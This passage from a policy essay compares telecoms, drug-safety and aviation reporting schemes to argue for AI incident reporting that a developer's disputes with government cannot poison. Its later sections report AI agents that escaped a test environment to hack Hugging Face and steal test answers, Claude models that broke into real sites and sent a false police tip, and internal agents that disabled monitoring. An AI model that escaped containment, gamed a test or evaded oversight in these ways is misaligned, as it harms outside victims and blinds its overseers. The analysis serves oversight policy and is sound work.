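| Result | Committee still active after 40 years | Survived sanctions, but its workload was set to shrink | Empty since January 2025 |

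A body's legal basis explains less of this than one might expect. Presidents created both NSTAC and the Cyber Safety Review Board as advisory bodies by executive order, yet NSTAC was still working after forty years, while the Board lost all its members less than three years after its first members took their seats.

The difference in how much the parties needed each body seems more important. The military wanted reliable communications, and the telephone companies wanted their networks working again after an emergency. Huawei wanted British customers, and British operators wanted its equipment. Once Britain told operators to stop buying some of that equipment, the oversight board expected operators to submit far fewer new products to the centre. The Cyber Safety Review Board benefited a wider group, but that group was less committed to it. Thousands of organisations could learn from its account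 of a breach, but the hacked company might not want one written.

The kind of work mattered too. NSTAC made plans, while the other bodies also made judgements that could embarrass a company or a government. An AI testing body has to make such judgements, so it will probably attract more opposition than an emergency planning group. Governments could keep testing and emergency planning separate, so that if a developer and a testing body disagreed over a result, the developer's engineers would still know whom to call about a stolen model.

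Ownership is another weakness that governments can fix in advance. The Huawei centre needed almost 18 months after the first US listing to move into a company outside the sanctions. If the centre had been separately owned from the start, the listing might not have applied to it. AI testers have a similar problem, as the US export order on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. A testing body could arrange an export licence that stays valid when the government restricts a developer's other users.

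A statute would also help an AI testing body, since a commerce secretary renamed and redirected CAISI by announcement. But a statute does not guarantee that a body's posts are filled. Congress established CISA by law, yet the agency has had no leader since January 2025, as Rosenzweig (2026) points out in *Quo iisti CSRB?*. The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its new board inside CISA. To prevent another empty board, Congress could let members stay until their successors arrive and require them to finish any investigation they have started.

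## Pharmaceuticals: separating the safety regulator from the buyer

A drug company in a dispute with a government can't lawfully respond by withholding safety reports. It usually sends them to a medicines regulator that doesn't negotiate prices or deliveries, so the officials who read about side effects work in a different office from those who are angry about a late shipment. Unlike cooperation in the telecoms bodies, which depended on how much each party needed them, this reporting is compulsory.

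Vaccine disputes in Europe and the Philippines strained this arrangement. A third dispute, over bird flu samples from Indonesia, concerned material that a government could stop sharing.

### How companies report side effects

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs before sale and monitors them afterwards. According to eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, part of the online code of federal regulations, a manufacturer has 15 calendar days to report an event that is adverse, serious and unexpected. These words have exact meanings:

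- An event is adverse if it is associated with use of the drug, "whether or not considered drug related". Overdoses count, and so does a drug's failure to work.
- It is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other events can count if the patient may need treatment to prevent one of these.
- It is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific version. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

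Suppose a man taking a new heart drug goes into hospital with liver failure. The manufacturer may suspect his drinking, but it still has to report the case and then investigate. Establishing the cause could take months. For cases from studies done after approval, the deadline applies only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the harm.

Less urgent events go into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annually. Distributors must report too, either to the FDA or to the manufacturer within five days. If a manufacturer doesn't keep records and send reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval, which ends its sale.

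The FDA recognised that fear of prosecution or liability would make companies reluctant to disclose these events (Law Journal Newsletters, 2013). The rule therefore states that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and that the company may deny that it did. A federal statute (govinfo, *Safety report disclaimers*) extends similar protection to reports about food, medical devices and cosmetics.

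Like the Pentagon's rule on cyber incidents, the disclaimer only keeps a report from counting as proof of fault by itself. The FDA can still act on what it learns, and an injured patient can still sue using other evidence. Drug companies especially need this modest protection because they have to report many events that their products may not have caused.

The FDA doesn't buy drugs for the public or set their prices. A different agency negotiates some prices for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The two agencies have separate staff and legal duties, but they answer to the same cabinet secretary, and a determined secretary could put pressure on either.

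### AstraZeneca: a lawsuit during a safety review

In August 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine for the member states. The company delivered only 30 million of the 120 million doses due in the first quarter of 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). Meanwhile, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was investigating very rare blood clots in people who had received the vaccine.

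| Date | Delivery dispute | Blood clots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2020 | AstraZeneca warns that it will miss its early deliveries | |
| 30 January 2021 | The EU begins requiring authorisation for vaccine exports | |
| 15 March | | Italy suspends the vaccine, following other countries |
| 18 March | | EMA's safety committee confirms that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| 7 April | | The committee concludes that the clots are a very rare side effect |
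| 14 April | | EMA announces a further review at the EU health commissioner's request |
| 23 April | The Commission sues AstraZeneca | |
| 18 June | A Brussels court orders 50 million more doses by 27 September | |
| 3 September | The two sides settle | |

DW's *EU sues AstraZeneca over delayed vaccine deliveries* (2021) gives the date of the lawsuit. The auditors also date the suit for faster deliveries to April, and they list a separate case over late delivery from March. Either way, the Commission was in open conflict with AstraZeneca while EMA was assessing the risks of its vaccine.

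The conflict doesn't seem to have changed EMA's findings. In March its safety committee found no overall increase in blood clots and no problem with particular batches or factories, according to FAMHP, the Belgian medicines regulator. On 14 April, a week after confirming the new side effect, EMA still judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks (*AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*, 2021). EMA could have exaggerated the clots to hurt AstraZeneca or played them down to protect supplies, but it disclosed the risk and continued to support the vaccine.

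National authorities were also helping to collect reports of suspected clots, as EMA's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* describes, so AstraZeneca couldn't have stopped EMA's investigation by refusing to cooperate.

Nine days before the lawsuit, the health commissioner asked EMA for a further review that would weigh the vaccine's risks against the benefits of continuing to vaccinate, and consider advice on second doses. This would help governments decide how to use the vaccine. The timing looks suspicious, but the Commission was demanding more doses, so it had little to gain from frightening people away from them.

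The lawsuit was about deliveries. The Commission wanted at least 120 million doses by the end of June, but the judge ordered only 80.2 million in total by late September, with AstraZeneca owing €10 for each missing dose (Guarascio and Smout, 2021, *EU loses bid for speedier AstraZeneca vaccine deliveries*). Under the settlement, AstraZeneca agreed to supply the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022 (European Commission, 2021, *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021*).

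Safety findings may have influenced purchasing. DW reported that the EU had decided not to buy optional extra doses amid evidence of the clots. The late deliveries were also a good reason to buy elsewhere, so it is hard to tell how much the clots mattered. Either way, a buyer should be free to act on safety findings, as long as it can't influence them.

### How separate were the regulators?

National regulators faced political pressure, though the known examples had little to do with the delivery dispute. Italy's medicines agency, AIFA, said it had suspended the vaccine in line with other European countries (*precautionary suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine*, 2021). *Italian regulator says AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions are 'political'* (Prentis) reports that AIFA's director, Nicola Magrini, called the vaccine safe and the suspension "a political one", and said Italy had acted because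 Germany, France and others preferred to stop and check. Three days after the suspension, and after consulting the health minister, AIFA (2021) announced that it would lift the ban as soon as EMA's medicines committee released its opinion the next day.

Emails leaked by hackers had already revealed pressure on EMA itself. In the emails, from November 2020, before the dispute with AstraZeneca, EMA officials worried about the Commission's timetable for approving the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks* (Patnaik and Hordijk, 2021) reports that one official described a "rather tense" call with a commissioner. EMA confirmed that individual emails were authentic but said the hackers had selected and assembled them in a misleading way. EMA and the Commission both denied political interference. EMA recommended the Pfizer vaccine on 21 December, after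 resolving questions about manufacturing quality. Britain had approved it weeks earlier.

The buyer and the regulator also partly overlapped. The auditors found that the Commission's health department led vaccine purchasing. The health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, had asked EMA for the April review, and in September she welcomed the settlement with AstraZeneca. The groups that oversaw and negotiated the purchases included heads of national medicines agencies and members of EMA's medicines committee, which carried out the April review. Their expertise was useful, since the auditors criticised the lack of any expertise requirement for the board overseeing the purchases. But experts who have helped to buy a vaccine may find it harder to judge its risks impartially.

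EMA's findings still appear to have been independent, but the evidence is incomplete because improper pressure would mostly happen in private calls and emails, and the leak covers only a few weeks before the dispute.

### Dengvaxia: what happened after a company disclosed a risk

Dengvaxia is a dengue vaccine made by the French company Sanofi. In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving it to schoolchildren aged 9 to 14 in the regions with the most dengue, according to *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*. The campaign involved more than 800,000 children (Fatima and Syed (2018), in *Dengvaxia controversy*).

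In November 2017 Sanofi disclosed that its dengue vaccine could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. A second dengue infection is often worse than the first, and the vaccine may act like a first infection in someone who has never been infected. Other countries updated their labels and guidelines, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*. The Philippines suspended its programme, and the government asked Sanofi for its money back.

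Sanofi refunded the unused doses but not the used ones, arguing that a refund for those would imply the vaccine didn't work. Its argument shows how a commercial dispute can turn into one about safety. A rule that safety reports are not admissions doesn't cover how a refund should be interpreted.

The Public Attorney's Office, which gives poor Filipinos free legal help, autopsied five vaccinated children in January 2018. An expert panel reported in February no direct link between the deaths and the vaccine, according to a timeline on TechNet-21, a website for immunisation specialists. The office also filed a civil case against the former health secretary, Janette Garin, and other officials over the programme. In 2019 state prosecutors moved to bring criminal charges against Garin, other officials and Sanofi employees.

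The same lawyers were therefore investigating the deaths and suing over the programme, which is nearly the opposite of leaving safety questions to a neutral regulator. The programme still deserved investigation, because some scientists had warned about the risk before Sanofi confirmed it.

The effects spread to other health programmes. On 11 January some parents in Zamboanga refused deworming treatment for their children because of the scare. Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, measured the wider damage by comparing a 2018 survey of 1,500 people with results from 2015:

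| Share who strongly agreed that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% |

The survey used nationally representative sampling, and the drops are too large to be chance. But it compared only two points in time, three years apart, and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall came from Sanofi's disclosure. Larson called the announcement "a spark" that set off existing political tensions. The figures also count only people who *strongly* agreed, so someone who went from strongly agreeing to agreeing appears as a loss.

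Confidence later partly recovered. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines* reports that 92% of Filipinos considered vaccines safe in 2024, compared with 98% in 2015. These figures include everyone who agreed, so they are not comparable with the 21% in Larson's survey. In the meantime, the scare lowered vaccination rates, which contributed to outbreaks of measles and polio, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*.

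Philippine officials had little separation between regulator and buyer to protect them. The country's drug regulator belonged to the health department, which had also bought the vaccine and run the vaccination campaign. When the department tried to reassure parents, it was also defending its own decisions.

### Indonesia: withholding viruses to get a better deal

Flu viruses change constantly, so scientists need recent samples to track them and make vaccines. For decades, countries had sent samples to a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates, and the laboratories passed suitable strains to manufacturers. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country.

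Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission. Indonesians might be unable to afford the vaccine or have to wait behind richer countries that had reserved supplies.

Withholding the samples made it harder to tell whether the virus was becoming more contagious between people, which endangered Indonesians as well as everyone else. But the samples were the best leverage Indonesia had. It had a fair complaint about who benefited from them, and the existing system gave it no reliable way to get a share of those benefits.

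After four years of negotiation, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It tied sharing to benefits in three ways:

1. Countries undertake to share flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic with WHO's laboratory network.
2. A vaccine manufacturer that receives those viruses signs a contract with WHO and accepts at least two commitments from a list. It can promise WHO at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as a donation, for example, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
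3. Companies that use the network together pay half its running costs, initially about $28 million a year.

WHO distributes the vaccine according to need, so a country doesn't have to bargain over each sample. A manufacturer in a dispute with Indonesia would still owe WHO what it had promised. The framework protects cooperation mainly by making it hard for either side to use a shipment as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

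The contracts bind the companies, but the framework can't force a government to send samples because it is not a treaty. Its definition of the materials that trigger a contract left out genetic sequence data, so a manufacturer that can build a vaccine from a published sequence may never need to take a sample or sign a contract.

### What an AI regime could copy

AI regulators could copy the low threshold for reporting drug side effects. A developer would have to report a serious event involving its model without first deciding whether the model was at fault. For example, the maker of Heron, the invented model from earlier, would report that an agent had copied files to an outside server even if it suspected the customer had set the agent up badly. The rule would state that a report is not an admission of fault.

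"Unexpected" would have to be defined against a reference document, as it is for drugs. Many AI developers publish system cards, which describe how a model performed and failed in testing. An event could count as unexpected if the card doesn't mention it or describes only a milder version. Developers might then list every imaginable failure to avoid having to report them, so someone else would have to check the cards, as the FDA approves drug labels.

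AI reports should also come from more than one source. Cloud companies that sell access to another developer's model resemble drug distributors, so they could likewise choose whether to report to the developer within days or directly to the authority. Under such a rule, Amazon could have notified a technical office about Fable 5 in June 2026 instead of the Treasury secretary.

Separating the buyer from the safety regulator would take more than creating two offices. The staff who receive AI safety reports shouldn't buy models, negotiate contracts or advise the people who do, and the buying department shouldn't appoint or dismiss them. If that department asks for a safety review, the regulator should disclose the request, as EMA did in April 2021. The United States would also need to separate testing models from imposing export controls on them, because the Commerce Department does both.

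The flu framework suggests settling in advance what those who share information get back. Developers that report jailbreaks could receive warnings from other developers and from the government, guaranteed to continue during a dispute. The duty to give something back should apply to anyone who receives the information in any form, because anyone who reads a description of a jailbreak can use it. In this respect, a jailbreak is more like a virus's genetic sequence than a vial of the virus.

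Other parts of the drug system would be much harder to reproduce. Drug regulators share agreed definitions of an adverse event, while US agencies use both broad and narrow definitions of an AI incident. Regulators also approve drugs before sale, so a company that hides side effects can lose its right to sell the drug. American AI developers need no such approval. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, a developer risks a sanction by reporting a problem and may risk nothing by staying silent, unless somebody else finds out.

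AI models also change more often than drugs. A developer can alter a model's filters within days, so ten reports about Heron might concern several different versions. Drug reports include the dose and lot number where the company has them, and AI reports would likewise need to include the model version and the safeguards in use.

AI investigators do have one advantage over drug investigators, in that they can repeat an incident more safely. Drug reports record whether a reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when the patient took it again, which can help establish the cause, but deliberately repeating a serious reaction could kill someone. If a developer has kept the right version of its model and a record of what happened, investigators can rerun the same task hundreds of times in a sealed test environment and change one safeguard at a time.

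## Incident reporting: when the receiver of a report can also punish

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer that discovers an incident can often choose whether to tell anyone. In deciding, it has to consider whether an official might use the report against it, which is more likely when the developer is in a dispute with the government, even one unrelated to the incident.

It is hard to get a company to report incidents when it has something to lose, even though few people object to incident reporting in principle. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security, and trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat intelligence came second in importance.

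### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a developer considers only its own costs. It reports an incident when:

B + dD > rS

- B is the benefit of reporting, such as technical help or goodwill.
- d is the chance that someone discovers the incident if the developer conceals it, and D is what the discovery would cost.
- r is the chance that an authority uses the report against the developer, and S is what that would cost.

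For Heron, the invented model whose agent copied files to an outside server, the assumed values are B = 2, d = 0.3, D = 20 and S = 50, with the costs and benefits in millions of dollars.

| Situation | B + dD | rS | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal relations: r is 0.1 | 8 | 5 | Report |
| A dispute raises r to 0.3 | 8 | 15 | Stay silent |
| The dispute continues, but a use limit cuts r to 0.05 | 8 | 2.5 | Report |
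| The dispute continues with no use limit, but a legal duty to report raises D to 60 | 20 | 15 | Report |

I invented these numbers, and different ones could reverse any row. In this example, the developer stops reporting once r passes 0.16, so it might take little to silence a developer. The legal duty helps by making concealment worse for the developer, but it would fail if the dispute got bad enough to push r above 0.4. Better detection could also help, since with r at 0.3 and no legal duty, the developer would report if it thought the chance of discovery was above 0.65.

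The model leaves out the harm to others when a developer stays silent, and preventing that harm is the main reason to want reports. It treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, although a developer can file two vague sentences and withhold the logs. It also treats each incident separately, although one honest report may lead investigators to others.

Because the model starts after the incident, it also leaves out how careful the developer was beforehand, which matters for designing a use limit. If a report protected Heron's maker from every consequence of the file copying, the company would report readily but have less reason to prevent the next incident.

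### How aviation separates reports from penalties

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) keeps reports away from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that punishes pilots. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, after a crash investigation had revealed how little information people in aviation were sharing, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. Within four months the FAA had agreed that the reports would go instead to the space agency NASA, which doesn't license or fine pilots.

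The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and notices just in time can send NASA a form with her name on a detachable strip. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it, with her name attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the accident investigators. Otherwise, they can contact her with questions before they stamp the strip and send it back as her receipt. They keep no copy of the strip, and they delete anything else that could identify her or other people in the report.

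She then has two protections. The FAA may not use her report, "or information derived therefrom", in an enforcement action, so it can't build a case from leads in the report. This ban is much stronger than the Pentagon's rule on cyber incidents or the disclaimer on drug reports, which only stop a report from counting as proof by itself.

The FAA can still punish her if it learns about the mistake some other way, for example from an air traffic controller. Here the other protection applies. The FAA may find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

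- She broke the rule by accident.
- The case involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) notes that pilots can file as many reports as they like, but can use this waiver only once in five years.

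In the model's terms, the ban on enforcement use lowers r. The waiver raises B, because filing a report gives the pilot some protection if the FAA hears about the mistake from someone else.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics use the system heavily. By 2012 it was receiving more than 60,000 reports a year, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. Its reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary activity and conversation at critical stages of a flight. The FAA wrote in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

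The figures can't show how often mistakes happen, though. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so the database probably overrepresents mistakes that pilots fear being punished for. NASA also doesn't keep the reporter's name, which makes it hard to ask follow-up questions later.

Anonymity would be harder to copy for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report that an unreleased model had escaped from a hacking test would identify its maker to anyone who followed the industry. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. That could work for common, minor failures, but a serious incident would probably still be recognisable, so the developer would have to rely on the limit on how reports can be used.

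The aviation exceptions would suit AI fairly well. A near miss would get full protection, while a report of an incident that damaged another company would go to investigators with the developer's name on it.

### What the AI laws require

California, New York and the European Union have all made some incident reports compulsory. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways:

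1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through routes such as weapons assistance or an unsupervised cyberattack.
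3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a much wider definition, which includes events that could have caused harm. Heron's stolen files would count under that definition but probably not under California's.

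New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition as SB 53. The EU's AI Act has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
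| Receiver | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Who can punish | Attorney General | The same new office, and the Attorney General | European Commission |

California comes closest to the aviation model because the office that receives reports, the Office of Emergency Services, doesn't bring cases. But the separation is weak. The incident section, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts reports from public records requests but lets either that office or the Attorney General pass them to other state agencies, the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The section doesn't limit how reports can be used, so nothing in it stops the Attorney General from relying on a developer's report in a case against that developer.

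That may be deliberate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which preceded SB 53, recommended incident reporting partly because existing regulators could then address the risks it uncovered. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law mainly as a way of producing evidence for future policy. California can pursue both aims, but a company that fears action by regulators may be less helpful in providing that evidence.

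New York also moved the reports away from its Attorney General. The original bill gave the Attorney General access to developers' unredacted safety plans, but the final version sends safety reports to a new office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk says the new office can enforce parts of the Act, so a New York developer will report to an office that can bring a case against it. The office can also write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it might be able to promise by regulation not to use reports in certain cases.

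Both states ask only for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Such a short report gives a prosecutor little to use, but other developers wouldn't learn much from it either.

### Whether a state receiver helps in a federal dispute

Reporting to a state office has obvious advantages for a developer in conflict with the federal government. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't buy models for the Pentagon or impose export controls, and the president can't order it to stop reading reports. Even if every federal agency had cut off Heron's maker, the company would still have to send its report to California, and the office would still have to review it.

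The office could then send the report to the federal government. SB 53 requires it to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report, but doesn't mention disputes between the developer and the recipient.

California and New York can also each approve a federal reporting standard as a substitute for their own, which would spare companies from filing the same report several times. In California, each developer chooses whether to use the substitute, so one that distrusted federal officials could keep reporting to the state. That choice would be worth preserving in any federal law.

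Arnold and Llerena want more reports to reach the federal government, because states often lack the expertise and resources to handle national security risks. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict such sharing. They have a point, since a warning about a dangerous model is of little use to an office that can't act on it. But a developer that the Pentagon has banned would probably see those restrictions as a reason to be frank. California could serve both needs by sharing reports only with federal agencies that agree in writing not to use them in a procurement or export decision against the developer.

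States also have disputes with developers. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users when California brought its case in November 2026. Having a state receive reports protects a company from a federal dispute only while the company is on good terms with that state.

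### Europe: the Commission and Elon Musk's companies

In the EU, the European Commission receives incident reports and can also fine the companies that send them. The maximum fine for a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, but it doesn't bar the Commission from acting on a report. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. A report sent to the Commission could therefore reach the US government.

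The Commission has been in open conflict with X, Elon Musk's social network, which has belonged to the same group as the AI developer xAI since March 2025. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over X's paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. In January 2026 the Commission opened a further investigation under the same law into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding xAI's chatbot, Grok, to the platform, including the risk of sexualised fake images of real people.

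This puts xAI in an awkward position, even though none of it was about incident reports. In 2025 the company signed the safety chapter of the voluntary code that sets the reporting deadlines. If Grok had a serious incident, xAI would report it to the AI Office, which is in the same Commission department as the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. An account of how Grok failed could greatly help people investigating whether X had assessed Grok's risks.

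The dispute therefore shows how spillover could happen in Europe, though it doesn't show that it has happened. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether xAI was reporting less than its rivals. The Commission could lower the risk by publishing a rule that bars its platform investigators from seeing AI incident reports, or that requires them to make a formal request the company can contest.

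### The Hugging Face break-in

The first big test of American incident reporting came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests switched off, in what was meant to be a sealed environment. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. According to the state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

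Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. No law clearly required OpenAI to disclose this. Nobody had died or been injured, so only California's fourth definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have used deception and that the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but they doubted that the incident showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. In August a state emergency official told lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

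OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence for voluntary reporting because the company had little chance of keeping the incident secret (in the model, d was already high). According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

Incidents that no victim noticed are more revealing. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May attack in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Many of the others may have been trivial, and a company has no general duty to publish every failed test. Still, the model predicts roughly this pattern when discovery is unlikely and no law requires a report.

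OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, investigate the break-in. Their investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Those subjects were the most likely to matter in a lawsuit, so OpenAI may have wanted to disclose what its agents did without adding to its legal risk over what its managers had known.

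In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have changed its position because of what it learned from the break-in, but it also had a competitive reason. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny. A wider legal duty would make OpenAI's rivals disclose their incidents too.

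### Anthropic's disclosures and the federal inquiry

Anthropic had more reason than any other developer to fear how the federal government would use its reports. The Pentagon had blacklisted it, and in June a finding from Amazon had led to an export order. The model would predict that a developer in this position stays silent, but Anthropic disclosed a series of embarrassing incidents.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic revealed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our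 evaluations and internal use*, the company added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one July case, Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Several things may explain this candour. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so it may gain more from openness than the B of 2 used in the model. The chance of discovery had also risen, because after July any company with strange entries in its server logs had reason to suspect an AI agent. And Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly, which gave officials less scope to use the disclosures selectively.

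Meanwhile, reports appeared on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was conducting a wide-ranging inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

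The FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and said it had sent demands for testimony to people at other companies, which suggests the inquiry wasn't simply part of the administration's conflict with Anthropic. It had started the inquiry in the summer, when the break-ins gave any consumer protection agency an obvious reason to ask questions. The public evidence doesn't show whether the companies' disclosures prompted the inquiry.

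Even an inquiry opened in good faith raises r. The FTC has power over unfair and deceptive practices, so its lawyers will probably compare what a company promised about safety with what happened. A detailed incident report gives them an account of what happened.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, subpoenaed it on 30 September and sued it on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than SB 53. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants two OpenAI entities to pay $2,500 each for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled.

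OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the break-in.

Whether the suit punishes reporting depends on the part of the suit in question. A useful test is whether the state would have had the same evidence if OpenAI had said nothing. For the break-in itself, it mostly would have, because Hugging Face had found the intrusion and a subpoena could have uncovered where it came from. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also blames human decisions, including disabling the safeguards and failing to isolate the test properly. If a state couldn't sue over that kind of carelessness, developers would have little reason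 to take care.

If the allegation about the 80 incidents succeeds, the developer will be punished for its silence, and other developers will learn that an investigator may eventually compare their private records with their public statements. That increases what they stand to lose by concealing incidents, D, and should encourage disclosure.

The complaint also relies on disclosures OpenAI made voluntarily. Boone reports that Bonta cited an early October announcement that OpenAI's internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a November research report in which the company found that more capable models were harder to supervise. OpenAI published both while Bonta was investigating it. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that the company should delay publishing similar research.

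A use limit modelled on aviation would have changed less than OpenAI might hope, because it would cover only reports to an official receiver. These statements were public, and no court would ignore them. The limit would also give developers a reason to tell the receiver more than they told the public. That would help officials but leave less information for outside researchers, who have done much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face break-in.

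### Whether disclosure has fallen

So far there is no clear sign that companies are disclosing fewer incidents. OpenAI announced that monitoring had been disabled within days of California's subpoena. Anthropic described its models' actions on government websites nine days after the first reports of the wider FTC inquiry. If investigations were making companies disclose less, the change would likely have begun in early October.

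This evidence is weak in several ways. Companies may have prepared those disclosures before the investigations escalated. Better models also cause more incidents, so the number of disclosures could rise while the share of incidents that companies disclose falls. California sued only in November, which leaves less than three weeks to look for an effect. Developers could also respond by writing vaguer accounts or taking longer to publish them, and a simple count would not show either change.

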